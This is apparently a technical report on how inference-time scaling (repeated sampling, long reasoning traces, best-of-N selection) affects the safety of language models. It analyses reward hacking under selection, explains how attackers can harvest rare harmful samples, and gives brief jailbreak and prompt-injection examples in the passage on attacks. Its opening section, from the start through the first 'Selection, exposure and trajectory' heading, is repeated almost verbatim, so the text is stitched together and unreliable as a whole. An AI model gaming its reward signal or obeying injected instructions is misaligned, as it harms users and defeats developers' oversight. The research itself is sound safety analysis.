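# Inference-time scaling, distribution shift and the robustness of language model alignment

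## What extra computation at inference changes

A large language model is a program that continues text. It computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) from the text so far, draws one, appends it, and repeats until it draws an end marker. Inference is running the model after training. Inference-time scaling means using more computation during inference in the hope of a better answer, by drawing more samples, reasoning for longer or searching among partial answers. This is now common practice. When OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models in July 2026, each of the three sizes had roughly five or six settings for reasoning effort, which control how long the model reasons (Raschka, *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*, 2026).

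Developers also train models to behave acceptably, for instance to refuse help with building a weapon. They do most of that training, and much of the testing, on single answers of limited length. This leaves open whether the same model will behave acceptably when it runs a thousand times on one request or reasons for much longer than it did in training. In 2025 the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences offered up to $500,000 per project for research on this question, under the title *Safety in the Inference-Time Compute Paradigm*.

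### A model as a distribution over texts

A language model is a probability distribution over texts, since the probability of a whole text is the product of its token probabilities. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) starts from this view. For any prompt, the model has a range of possible answers, some likely and some very rare. Strictly speaking, whether it refuses a request is therefore a matter of probability rather than a yes or no.

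Alignment training reshapes the spread. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which one they prefer, and the language model then learns to produce answers that score well. A penalty keeps the new distribution close to the old one. The usual yardstick for "close" is the KL divergence, which for distributions P and Q is

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln [P(x) / Q(x)],

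summed over all texts x and measured in nats because the logarithm is natural. Suppose a model refuses some request 99 times in 100, and after a change refuses it 90 times in 100. The divergence of the new behaviour from the old is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.99) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.01), or about 0.14 nats. (Swap the two and it is about 0.07; the measure is not symmetric.) That is a small number for a tenfold rise in compliance, which is worth remembering whenever someone offers a low KL divergence as reassurance.

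With reward r and a penalty of strength β, Korbak and colleagues showed, the ideal result of this training is

π*(x) = π₀(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z,

where π₀ is the original model and Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Training multiplies the old probability of each text by a factor that grows with its reward. The factor is never zero for any finite reward, so a harmful text that the original model could write becomes less likely without becoming impossible. Real training only approximates this formula, but the picture of a suppressed tail is a useful one.

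Refusal training applies the same methods to harmful requests, with a refusal as the answer to imitate or reward. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) describes a later method, deliberative alignment, which teaches a model to find the relevant passages of a written safety policy and reason over them before it replies. Safe behaviour then depends on the reasoning trace, the text a model writes while thinking. Training need not grade that text. Raschka points out that DeepSeek-R1, an open model from early 2025, was rewarded only for the final answer and its format.

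All of this training is limited in the length of reasoning it covers. *Reasoning Cache* (Wu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) includes this limit in the training objective: reinforcement learning maximises expected reward over traces no longer than a fixed budget, while the budget in use may be many times larger. Developers cannot simply raise the training budget to match, because memory and computing requirements rise steeply with length. Training is also limited in the number of samples, because standard methods grade answers one at a time, and in the prompts it covers, because any list of them is finite. A safety test that puts 1,000 prompts to a model, once each and at one effort setting, has the same three limits.

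### Forms of inference-time scaling

In parallel sampling, a system draws N complete answers independently and then uses a rule to select one. It may return the most common final answer, one that passes a check such as a program's unit tests, or the one that a reward model rates highest (best-of-N). N can be large. *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (2025) reports scores on programming-olympiad problems at 5,000 generations. Such numbers arise partly because each newly solved hard problem often takes exponentially more samples than the last, as *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026) notes.

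A longer reasoning trace puts the extra computation into one answer. Some models learn to write long traces through reinforcement learning, and a controller can also force a longer trace by blocking the stop signal. Because there is only one trace, a model that starts from a misconception has to notice and revise it along the way, which *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (Hariri, Chen and colleagues, 2026) singles out as a weakness.

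Search falls between the two. Beam search, the simplest version, extends several partial answers by a step, scores them, keeps the best few and drops the rest. How well this works seems to depend heavily on the score. *Taming Speculative Search for Test-Time Scaling in LLM Serving* (2026) reports that a 3-billion-parameter model, guided by a reward model that scores individual steps, roughly matched a 32-billion-parameter model on three mathematics datasets. In *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*, Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025) instead kept the partial answers to which the model itself assigned the highest probability. Across eight open models, they found that wider beams did not improve performance and often reduced it. Hariri and colleagues also observe that if the search drops every beginning that leads to a correct answer, later computation cannot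 recover that answer.

Test-time training goes further and updates the model's weights during use, for example on the user's own prompt. *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails* (2026) examines whether guardrails built for the original weights persist after such updates.

Hariri and colleagues conclude that evaluations should cover the whole inference system: the model, prompt, sampling settings, selection rule, stopping rule and budget. Their argument concerns accuracy, but it applies to safety with little change, because two systems with identical weights can return quite different answers.

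### Selection, exposure and trajectory

*Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025) defines distribution shift as training and test data coming from different joint distributions of inputs and outputs. Extra computation at inference can cause failures through three effects, which this report calls selection, exposure and trajectory. Not all three meet that definition, though discussions of inference-time scaling often attribute every resulting failure to distribution shift.

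## What extra computation at inference changes

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. It computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) based on the text so far, draws one, appends it, and repeats until it draws an end marker. Inference means running a trained model. Inference-time scaling means using more computation during inference to try to get a better answer, by drawing more samples, reasoning for longer or searching among partial answers. This is now common. Raschka noted in *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, released in July 2026, came in three sizes, each with roughly five or six settings for reasoning effort, which controls how long the model reasons.

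Developers also train models to behave acceptably, for instance to refuse help with building a weapon. They do most of that training, and much of the testing, on single answers of limited length. This leaves open whether the good behaviour survives when the same model runs a thousand times on one request, or reasons at far greater length than it did in training. In 2025 the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences issued a call for research on this subject, *Safety in the Inference-Time Compute Paradigm*, offering up to $500,000 a project.

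### A model as a distribution over texts

The probability of a text is the product of the token probabilities along it, so a language model is a probability distribution over texts. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) starts from this view. For any prompt, the model has a spread of possible answers, some likely and some very rare. Strictly speaking, then, the model refuses a given request with some probability.

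Alignment training reshapes the spread. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which one they prefer, and the language model then learns to produce answers that score well. A penalty keeps the new distribution close to the old one. The usual yardstick for "close" is the KL divergence, which for distributions P and Q is

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln [P(x) / Q(x)],

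where the sum runs over all texts x and the unit is the nat, because the logarithm is natural. Suppose a model refuses some request 99 times in 100, and after a change refuses it 90 times in 100. The divergence of the new behaviour from the old is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.99) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.01), or about 0.14 nats. (Swap the two and it is about 0.07; the measure is not symmetric.) That is a small number for a tenfold rise in compliance, which is worth remembering whenever someone offers a low KL divergence as reassurance.

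With reward r and a penalty of strength β, Korbak and colleagues showed, the ideal result of this training is

π*(x) = π₀(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z,

where π₀ is the original model and Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Training multiplies the old probability of each text by a factor that grows with its reward. The factor is never zero for a finite reward, so a harmful text that the original model could write becomes less likely without becoming impossible. Real training only approximates this formula, but the picture of a suppressed tail is a useful one.

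Refusal training applies similar methods to harmful requests, training the model to imitate refusals or rewarding it for them. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) describes a later method, deliberative alignment, which teaches a model to find the relevant parts of a written safety policy and reason about them before it replies. Safe behaviour then depends on the reasoning trace, the text a model writes while thinking. Training may not grade that text at all. Raschka points out that DeepSeek-R1, an open model from early 2025, was rewarded only for the final answer and its format.

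All of this training is limited in trace length, number of samples and range of prompts. In *Reasoning Cache*, Wu, Qu and colleagues (2026) define the reinforcement learning objective as expected reward over traces no longer than a fixed budget, though the budget in use may be many times larger. Developers cannot simply raise the training budget to match, because memory and computing requirements rise steeply with length. The number of samples is limited because standard methods grade answers one at a time, and any list of training prompts is finite. A safety test that gives a model 1,000 prompts, once each and at one effort setting, has all three limits.

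### Forms of inference-time scaling

In parallel sampling, a system draws N complete answers independently and then selects one. It may return the most common final answer, one that passes a check such as a program's unit tests, or the one a reward model rates highest, which is called best-of-N. N can be large. *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (2025) reports scores at 5,000 generations. *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026) notes one reason for using so many, which is that once the easy problems are solved, each additional one often takes exponentially more computation.

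Extra computation can go into a longer reasoning trace for a single answer. Reinforcement learning trains some models to write long traces, and a controller can also make a model continue by blocking its stop signal. Because there is only one trace, a model that starts from a misconception has to correct it along the way. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (Hariri, Chen and colleagues, 2026) singles out this weakness.

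Search works on unfinished answers. Beam search, the simplest version, extends several partial answers by a step, scores them and keeps only the best few. How well this works seems to depend heavily on the score. *Taming Speculative Search for Test-Time Scaling in LLM Serving* (2026) reports that a 3-billion-parameter model, with a reward model scoring individual steps, roughly matched a 32-billion-parameter model on three mathematics datasets. In *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*, Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025) instead kept the partial answers with the highest probability under the model itself, and found that wider beams did not improve results and often made them worse. Hariri and colleagues observe that if the search drops every partial answer that leads to a correct one, later computation cannot recover it.

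Test-time training updates the model's weights during use, for example by training on the user's prompt. *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails* (2026) raises the worry that guardrails fitted to one set of weights may not persist when those weights change.

Hariri and colleagues conclude that evaluations should cover the whole inference system, consisting of the model, prompt, sampling settings, selection rule, stopping rule and budget. Their argument is about accuracy, but it applies to safety with little change, because two systems with identical weights can return quite different answers.

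### Selection, exposure and trajectory

Extra computation at inference can cause failures by selection, by exposure or by trajectory, and only some of these failures are distribution shift in the strict sense. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025) defines a shift as a difference between the joint distributions of inputs and outputs from which training data and test data are drawn.

Sampling several answers and selecting one can change how often each answer is returned, even though the model stays the same. Suppose a model gives answer A 90 percent of the time and answer B 10 percent of the time, and a scoring model scores B higher. Selecting the higher-scoring of two samples returns B with probability 1 − 0.9², or 19 percent. Ousherovitch and Tewari (2026), in *Compute Aligned Training*, treat every such procedure as an operator that turns the model's distribution into a different,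 effective one. Standard training optimises single samples from the model's original distribution, although users receive answers from the effective one. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics, using a training objective designed for 64 attempts per problem. The model solved 67.6 percent of problems at least once in 64 attempts, compared with 59.8 percent after ordinary fine-tuning. Its single-attempt accuracy was 13.5 percent, compared with 15.8 percent, a difference not much larger than the measurement error.

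When a selector chooses among candidate answers, the returned answers follow a distribution the model wasn't trained on. The model still writes each candidate under ordinary conditions, so the danger comes from the selector. A reward model only approximates what people want, and taking the top score out of many can favour the answers it overrates, which is a form of reward hacking. With a reliable selector, the same shift makes the output safer.

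Exposure leaves the distribution alone. Each sample is as likely to be harmful as before, and there are more samples. If a model gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 draws, a single test will almost certainly miss it, while 1,000 draws will contain at least one with a probability of about 63 percent. This is no distribution shift at all; the tail was always there. It matters most where somebody can use one bad answer out of many. A person who receives the majority vote of 1,000 samples never meets the odd harmful one, whereas an attacker who reads all 1,000 keeps it. (The attacker is then selecting too, with harmfulness as the score, so in that case selection and exposure run together.)

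The two main attacks are jailbreaks and prompt injections. A jailbreak is an input that gets a safety-trained model to do what its developers trained it to refuse, for example by presenting a request for dangerous instructions as a scene in a novel. A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in material that an agent reads, meant to divert it from its user's task, such as a line on a web page telling an assistant to forward the user's e-mail. The US standards agency NIST uses the term more broadly. It distinguishes direct injection, which a user types in, from indirect injection (Swaney, 2024), and classifies jailbreaking as a type of direct injection. The software developer Simon Willison calls that a misclassification. He has a point, since the attacker in a jailbreak is the user, who is trying to get around the developer's rules, whereas a hidden instruction comes from a third party acting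 against the user.

The attack success rate at N, or ASR@N, is the share of harmful requests or goals for which at least one of N attempts succeeds. Suppose a tester tries 200 harmful requests ten times each, and 45 of the 2,000 attempts succeed, spread over 30 requests. The model then has a success rate per attempt of 2.25 percent and an ASR@10 of 15 percent. ASR@N measures exposure if the attempts repeat one fixed prompt, but it mixes exposure with a shift in the inputs if the attacker rewords the prompt each time.

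Trajectory is the effect of a model's own writing on what it writes next. Each token becomes part of the input for the next, so a long trace leads the model into contexts it created itself. A model trained by imitation learns to continue correct text written by other people, but in use it must continue its own. Researchers call this mismatch "exposure bias", though it is a trajectory effect and is unrelated to drawing many samples. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) traces the idea to 2015 and its best-known form to the AI researcher Yann LeCun in 2023. In that form, if each token has probability e of being wrong, a text of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. At one error per 1,000 tokens, a 1,000-token text would be correct only 37 percent of the time. The formula assumes that errors are independent, which isn't true of models that look back over their earlier text, and the dependence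 sometimes helps them.

Reinforcement learning narrows the gap because the model practises on its own text, but only up to the token budget used in training. Wu and colleagues report that, beyond this budget, some models stop early, while others continue from contexts unlike those in training and become repetitive and verbose. They have the model summarise its reasoning at intervals and restart from the summary, so that no single stretch exceeds the trained length. A 4-billion-parameter model trained this way with a budget of 16,000 tokens improved from 40 percent to nearly 70 percent on a mathematics contest as its budget at inference grew to about half a million tokens. This is consistent with unfamiliar, overlong contexts causing the failures, though practice with summaries may account for part of the gain.

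*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) provides the cleanest test. It asked models to keep a running sum of numbers looked up in a list, and planted errors in the record of earlier turns at controlled rates. Accuracy at turn 100 fell somewhat even with an error-free history, so length alone had an effect. It fell further as the planted errors became more frequent, and larger models were no less affected. However, the earlier errors did not affect models that reasoned before answering, so longer reasoning can evidently fix some trajectory problems, although it can also cause them.

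In theory, too, a model can run past its training length without becoming less accurate. Takanami and Pehlevan (2026), in *How Does Chain-of-Thought Supervision Teach Models to Reason?*, analysed a small attention model that learns a few steps of a standard optimisation procedure and then runs for many more. With enough training steps and enough examples in the prompt, the model recovers the exact procedure, and extra length does no harm. Otherwise its error may stay bounded, grow quadratically as uncorrected mistakes add up, or grow exponentially as each step magnifies the error from the one before. With short prompts, more training on worked steps at first makes long runs less accurate. Language models are far more complex, so these results are best taken as a description of possible outcomes.

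Whether longer reasoning traces are more accurate also depends on the model. Agarwal and colleagues found that on hard problems, DeepSeek-R1 was right in 61 percent of its shorter traces and 48 percent of its longer ones, while Qwen3-32B was right in 22 percent of its shorter traces and 45 percent of its longer ones. They suspect the training algorithm causes the difference. Forcing models to reason past their own stopping points tends to hurt. *Test-Time Scaling of Reasoning Models for Machine Translation* (2025) reports that 55 of 64 quality scores dropped when eight models were made to do this.

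When a trajectory reaches lengths or states outside those seen in training, the model faces a distribution shift in the strict sense. Statisticians would call this covariate shift, because the inputs change while the right response to any given input stays the same. Search can cause it early, because the scorer picks partial answers that the model would seldom have written and the model must continue from them. Test-time training instead changes the model itself, so even a familiar prompt gets a new distribution of answers.

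### What each kind of evidence can show

Under stated assumptions, theory can prove how far a selection rule moves a distribution or when a long process stays stable. How often a particular model gives rare harmful answers has to be measured. Repeated sampling measures this directly, but 1,000 draws on a prompt with no failures rule out, at 95 percent confidence, only failure rates above about 0.3 percent. The results also depend on the grader's accuracy. A grader that wrongly flags one in 500 harmless answers will flag at least one in a sample of 1,000 harmless answers about 86 percent of the time.

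Experiments on reasoning length have a different weakness, which is that length is hard to vary on its own. Models write more on harder problems, so comparing naturally long and short traces mixes the effects of length and difficulty. Forcing a model to continue avoids this problem but puts the model in a state it might never have reached by itself. Changing the effort setting is closer to real use, but the setting may alter more than length.

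Measurements inside a model can locate the point in a trace where a refusal forms or weakens. To show that an internal signal causes the refusal, researchers have to alter the signal and check whether the behaviour changes. Developers' tests cover the products people use, including their filters, but at settings the developers chose. Trials of a remedy can show that it protects against the attacks tested, but an attacker who knows about the remedy is a harder test.

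Most of the trajectory evidence above concerns sums, contest mathematics and translation. It shows that long traces can lead a model into contexts unlike its training data. But whether a model keeps count through step 100 may not predict whether it would refuse a harmful request at that point, so safety experiments need to measure refusal directly.

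## Theory of choosing the best of many samples

Best-of-N is simple enough that we can describe exactly how it changes a model's answers. For each prompt, the system draws N candidates from a reference model, scores them with a reward model and returns the one with the highest score. At the same KL divergence from the reference model, this selection can make the output much safer or much less safe, depending on where unsafe answers fall in the reward model's ranking.

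### The distribution of returned answers

Each possible answer has a percentile u between 0 and 1, equal to the share of the reference model's answers that score no higher. An answer at u = 0.9 scores at least as well as 90 percent of the reference model's answers. If no single answer is common and ties are rare, the percentile of a random sample from the reference model is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

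The best of N candidates has a percentile below u only when all N candidates do. The candidates are independent, so this happens with probability u^N. The density is the derivative,

p(u) = N u^(N−1).

A single sample has density 1 at every percentile, so N u^(N−1) is also the factor by which selection multiplies an answer's probability. At N = 100, the top answer becomes 100 times as likely and an answer at the 99th percentile becomes 37 times as likely, but even an answer at the 95th percentile becomes only about 0.6 times as likely as before.

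The KL divergence of the returned answers from the reference model is the average logarithm of this factor over the returned answers. That average is ln N + (N − 1)·E[ln u]. The expected value of ln u under the new density is −1/N, which gives

D = ln N − (N − 1)/N.

This comes to 1.84 nats at N = 16, 3.62 at N = 100 and 5.91 at N = 1,000.

Researchers long treated the formula for the KL divergence of best-of-N as exact. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) proved that it is only an upper bound. The formula overstates the divergence when a model is likely to repeat an answer, because choosing between identical answers has no effect. In the paper's simplest example, a model has two equally likely outputs, one of which scores higher. Best-of-N returns the better output with probability 1 − 2^(−N), so the true divergence never exceeds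 ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as N increases.

The error in the formula is at most 2N(N − 1) times the probability that two independent samples are identical. That probability is negligible for a long essay, so the formula is nearly exact there, but it is large for prompts with one obvious answer. When Beirami and colleagues tested the open model Gemma 9B on prompts such as "What is the capital of France?", the formula already overstated the divergence noticeably at about 20 samples. It would do the same for a model that nearly always refuses in the same words.

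They also derived a limit on the benefit. Suppose the reward model scores the best of N samples against one fresh sample. All N + 1 samples come from the same source, so the fresh one is the best with probability 1/(N + 1), and best-of-N wins at most N/(N + 1) of the time. This limit is 94 percent at N = 16 and 99 percent at N = 100. Going from 16 to 100 samples gains five percentage points in win rate, as scored by the reward model, and roughly doubles the divergence.

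### Opposite effects at the same divergence

Suppose 1 percent of a model's answers to some prompt contain a dangerous flaw. If the reward model ranks the flawed answers above all others, best-of-N returns a flawed answer whenever at least one of the N candidates is flawed. The probability of this is 1 − 0.99^N, which is 15 percent at N = 16 and 63 percent at N = 100. If the reward model ranks the flawed answers below all others, best-of-N returns one only when every candidate is flawed, which has probability 0.01^N, or 10^(−200) at N = 100. If the flaw is unrelated to the score, the probability of returning a flawed answer stays at 1 percent for any N.

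The divergence at N = 100 is 3.62 nats in all three cases, because the formula depends only on N. It measures how far the output has moved, but not in which direction.

Flawed answers can also rank just below the top. If they occupy the range from the 98th to the 99th percentile, their share of returned answers is 0.99^N − 0.98^N. This share rises from 1 percent at N = 1 to about 25 percent near N = 69, then falls to less than a hundredth of a percent at N = 1,000. A safety test at one value of N can therefore greatly overestimate or underestimate the risk at another.

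Beirami and colleagues suggest that their bound could help risk-management teams by guaranteeing that a deployed system does not drift too far from a safe reference model. This use calls for caution. By Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, a divergence of D nats means that the probability of any event can change by at most √(D/2). But with the best-of-N formula for D, this limit exceeds 1 from N = 20 onwards, so it rules nothing out, since no probability can change by more than 1.

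A cruder but more useful bound is that selection multiplies the probability of any answer by at most N, so a flaw that appears in one sample with probability p appears in the returned answer with probability at most Np. If p is one in a million, best-of-100 cannot raise it above one in 10,000, however bad the reward model. This is reassuring only if p is known to be that small. As the previous section noted, 1,000 samples without the flaw establish only that p is below about 0.3 percent, and best-of-100 could raise a rate of 0.3 percent to 26 percent.

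### The winner's curse and the turning point

The theory so far takes the ranking as given, but in practice the reward model learns it from data and gets some of it wrong. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares the result to the winner's curse in auctions, where the bidder with the highest estimate of an item's worth wins, and that estimate is usually too high.

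If all N candidates are equally good and the reward model's errors are independent and normally distributed, the highest score overstates the chosen answer's quality by an average of 1.8 standard deviations at N = 16 and 2.5 at N = 100.

In that example the curse is only a disappointment, since the returned answer is as good as any other. For extra samples to do harm, answers at the very top of the ranking must be worse than those a little further down. Let r(u) be the average true reward of answers at percentile u, where "true reward" means what people actually want from an answer. The average true reward of best-of-N is then

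f(N) = ∫ r(u) N u^(N−1) du,

with the integral running from 0 to 1. Take the earlier case in which the flawed 1 percent rank top. Let a sound answer be worth u and a flawed one nothing. The integral comes to N/(N + 1) × 0.99^(N+1). It starts at 0.49 for a single sample, peaks at 0.81 for nine or ten samples and is back down to 0.36 at N = 100. The reward model misjudges only one answer in a hundred, and yet from about N = 70 best-of-N does worse than not selecting at all.

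Khalaf and colleagues call this rise and fall inference-time reward hacking. Their main theorem, titled "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", states that as N grows, the average true reward either moves in one direction throughout or changes direction exactly once. It can rise steadily, fall steadily, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. The shape depends on r(u), and for large N the direction depends on the slope of r(u) near u = 1, where nearly all the weight lies. Hacking is therefore inevitable only if true reward falls at the top of the ranking, which is a milder claim than the title suggests.

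Even the milder claim is too strong as stated. Suppose the true reward is 1 for answers between the 40th and 60th percentiles and between the 99th and 99.9th, and 0 elsewhere. The average rises slightly from N = 1 to N = 2, falls to 0.09 by N = 8, climbs to 0.70 near N = 255 and then sinks towards zero. That is three turns. The proof takes a result about a fixed function and applies it to one that itself changes with N. A sound version follows from integrating by parts, for smooth r:

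f′(N) = ∫ r′(u) (−ln u) u^N du.

The factor −ln u is positive, so it does not affect where r′ changes sign, and weighting by u^N cannot add sign changes as N varies. The average therefore switches between rising and falling no more often than r(u) does. The theorem's conclusion holds if true reward has a single peak along the ranking. When there are several peaks, increasing N only until results first get worse may mean stopping at a peak that is not the highest.

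Khalaf and colleagues propose increasing N only up to the peak. Their algorithm, HedgeTune, takes a set of answers with both reward-model scores and true scores, converts the reward-model scores to percentiles, and solves for the N at which f′(N) = 0. It can also tune two gentler selection rules. Soft best-of-N picks among the candidates at random, with probability proportional to exp(λ × score), so λ = 0 gives ordinary sampling and a very large λ gives best-of-N. Best-of-Poisson draws a random number of candidates, one plus a Poisson variable, and returns the best. The exponential formula of Korbak and colleagues gives the smallest possible divergence from the reference model for a given expected score, and best-of-Poisson comes within 0.007 nats of that minimum.

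They tested this in two small experiments. In the first, which was synthetic, they had the 1.4-billion-parameter model Pythia write 60,000 answers to one prompt and made true reward fall as the score rose within a chosen fraction of the top-scoring answers. When that fraction was only 5 percent, tuned soft best-of-N gave about 10 percent more true reward than plain best-of-N from about 50 samples onwards. In the second, they trained 44-million-parameter reward models on up to 80,000 comparisons labelled by a larger reward model, whose scores they treated as true reward, and in some runs they corrupted a quarter of the labels. They then scored 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. Tuning recovered the peak in cases where true reward rose and then fell. When the small model disagreed with the large one throughout, the best setting was no selection.

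HedgeTune is difficult to apply because it needs true scores. Khalaf and colleagues suggest getting them once, from a slower and better judge, which seems workable for ordinary quality. But if a flaw occurs in one answer in 10,000, a random calibration set of a few thousand answers will probably contain no example of it, and HedgeTune will estimate the peak as if the flaw did not exist. Labelling mainly the highest-scoring answers would help, since those are the ones selected when N is large.

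This rise and fall was already known. In 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured overoptimisation of reward models by treating one fixed reward model as the true reward and training proxy models on its preferences. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) summarises their findings. Optimising the true reward gave a gain that grew with the square root of the KL divergence from the reference model, for both best-of-N and reinforcement learning. With a learned proxy, moving further from the reference model could make the answers worse.

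Aminian and colleagues also ran a small safety test, using OLMo-2, an open model with 1 billion parameters, to answer prompts from AttaQ, a dataset built to expose unsafe behaviour. Another language model judged the true quality of the answers. Best-of-N worked well with a strong reward model, but with a weak one the results got worse at large N, and soft best-of-N reduced this decline. The evidence is limited because it comes from one small generator and an automated judge, but the direction of the results agrees with the theory.

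### Coverage and pessimistic selection

The curve r(u) settles everything, and nobody knows it in advance. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, asked how much a selector can guarantee from two summary numbers instead. One is ε², the reward model's mean squared error on the reference model's own answers. The other is coverage, which describes how readily the reference model produces the answers one would like to have. For a better policy π*, it is

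C = E[π*(y) / π_ref(y)],

averaged over answers y drawn from π*. Suppose one answer in 100 is excellent and π* writes only those, in the same proportions as the reference model. The ratio is then 100 for each of them, and C = 100. A lower number means better coverage.

Huang and colleagues proved that every selection method falls short of π* by at least ¼√(Cε²) in some cases. With C = 100 and a typical error ε of 0.01, on a scale from 0 to 1, this bound is 0.025. The shortfall arises because the reward model can make all its errors on the one answer in 100 that matters, where its mean squared error can then be 100 times the overall average. Drawing more samples does not help, because their true rewards remain unknown.

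For best-of-N they found a guarantee with two parts. Leaving constants aside and taking rewards between 0 and 1, the shortfall is at most

C ln(1/ε)/N + ε√N.

The term with N in the denominator is the risk of never drawing an excellent answer, and it shrinks as N grows. The term with √N is the risk of choosing an overrated answer, and it grows with N. Because N controls both, even the best choice of N leaves a shortfall that scales with ε^(2/3), whereas the ideal would scale with ε. For ε = 0.001, the shortfall is roughly 0.01 instead of 0.001. Huang and colleagues constructed cases in which no choice of N does better.

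However, best-of-N with a well-chosen N comes close to the ideal if the ratio π*(y)/π_ref(y) has a modest maximum over all answers, not just a modest average. This covers tasks where each answer is either right or wrong, since π* can then be the reference model restricted to its right answers.

These guarantees depend heavily on how one measures the reward model's error. Aminian and colleagues derived a bound for best-of-N that does not grow with N. They assumed a limit on the reward model's worst error on any answer, whereas Huang and colleagues limited only the average error. With a worst-case limit, even the most overrated answer cannot be very bad. Limiting the average is the more realistic assumption for safety, because developers do not know their reward model's worst error.

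Huang and colleagues' remedy, InferenceTimePessimism, replaces picking the top-scoring answer with a rule that favours rare answers less. It aims for the policy with the highest expected score minus β times the chi-squared divergence from the reference model. That divergence is (C − 1)/2, where C is now the coverage of the new policy, so the penalty directly limits the coverage that allows errors to concentrate. KL divergence would penalise a hundredfold increase in an answer's probability quite lightly, because it takes the logarithm of the probability ratio, whereas chi-squared divergence squares the ratio.

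The resulting policy multiplies each answer's probability by

w(y) = max{0, (score − λ)/β}.

The algorithm draws N answers and uses them to find the λ that makes these weights average 1. It then goes through the answers, accepting each with a probability proportional to its weight, and returns the first it accepts. The weight rises linearly with the score, rather than exponentially as in the formula of Korbak and colleagues, so a few overrated answers cannot dominate the selection. With the right β, the method achieves the ideal rate. For any fixed β, its guarantee also holds however large N becomes, although measured performance can still fall if it starts above the guaranteed level.

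In the running example, with scores spread evenly from 0 to 1 and β = 0.02, λ is 0.8. Answers below the 80th percentile get no weight, and above it the weight rises from 0 to 10 for the highest-scoring answer. The flawed 1 percent of answers becomes 9.8 percent of the output, however many samples are drawn. Under best-of-N, their share exceeds 63 percent at N = 100 and keeps rising with N.

The experiments used mathematics and chemistry questions, four reward models and up to 8,192 samples per question. In one test, the small open model Phi-3-Mini answered questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. When the weakest reward model chose among its answers, best-of-N lowered accuracy by 5.6 percent compared with a single answer, while the pessimistic rule raised it by 0.9 percent, which is within the margin of error. With the strongest reward model, best-of-N raised accuracy by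 13.1 percent and the pessimistic rule by 12.4 percent. The pessimistic rule had the higher average in eight of the twelve combinations of task and reward model, though Huang and colleagues note that many of the differences are not statistically significant. They suspect that right-or-wrong scoring favoured best-of-N, as their theory predicts.

The comparison also favored the pessimistic rule, because its β was tuned while best-of-N was held at 8,192 samples, far more than the number at which its performance peaks with a weak reward model. The results therefore show that the pessimistic rule is safer when N is not tuned, but they are poor evidence that it beats best-of-N with a tuned N.

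### Expected reward and win rate

In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (March 2026) defended best-of-N. They objected that Huang and colleagues, who included Block, had measured success by expected true reward, a numerical average. Nobody observes such a number for chat or creative writing, because people only say which of two answers they prefer. Sriraman and Block therefore used the win rate, the probability that people would prefer the returned answer to a fresh sample from the reference model, with ties counting half.

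To match, they replaced squared error with pairwise error as the measure of the reward model's error. Pairwise error is roughly how often the reward model misorders two random answers. Squared error seems to be the wrong measure because doubling every score can greatly increase it without changing which answers best-of-N chooses.

Best-of-N does well on these terms. Up to constants, its shortfall in win rate is at most the product of N, the pairwise error and a logarithmic factor, plus a term for the part of π* that the reference model covers too thinly for N samples to reach. Sriraman and Block proved that, if N is well chosen, no method that only draws and scores samples can improve on this by more than a logarithmic factor. They also constructed cases in which the chi-squared rule does many times worse on win rate than a simpler method they proposed.

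N still has to be tuned, because the error part of the bound grows with N and best-of-N still leads to reward hacking when N is too large. As an alternative, Sriraman and Block propose drawing N answers and returning one at random from the top 1/M. When N is small, this is the same as best-of-N. When N is large, no answer becomes more than about M times as likely as it was before selection, so extra samples stop doing harm. The method requires choosing M but not computing a normalising constant. Sriraman and Block ran no experiments, and they expect best-of-N to remain the usual choice where people can tune it.

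The running example shows how the rules compare. The two regularised rules appear with many samples, where their results no longer depend on N.

| Selection rule | Flawed answers among those returned | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| One sample | 1% | 0.49 |
| Best of 10 | 9.6% | 0.81 |
| Best of 100 | 63% | 0.36 |
| Chi-squared rule, β = 0.02 | 9.8% | 0.84 |
| Random choice from the top tenth | 10% | 0.85 |

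With sensible settings, the rules perform about equally well in this example, and the small differences between them would not carry over to other examples. All of them make the flaw roughly ten times as common. Regularisation limits the increase to a chosen level, but the reward model still scores flawed answers higher. With M = 100, a random choice from the top hundredth would return only flawed answers.

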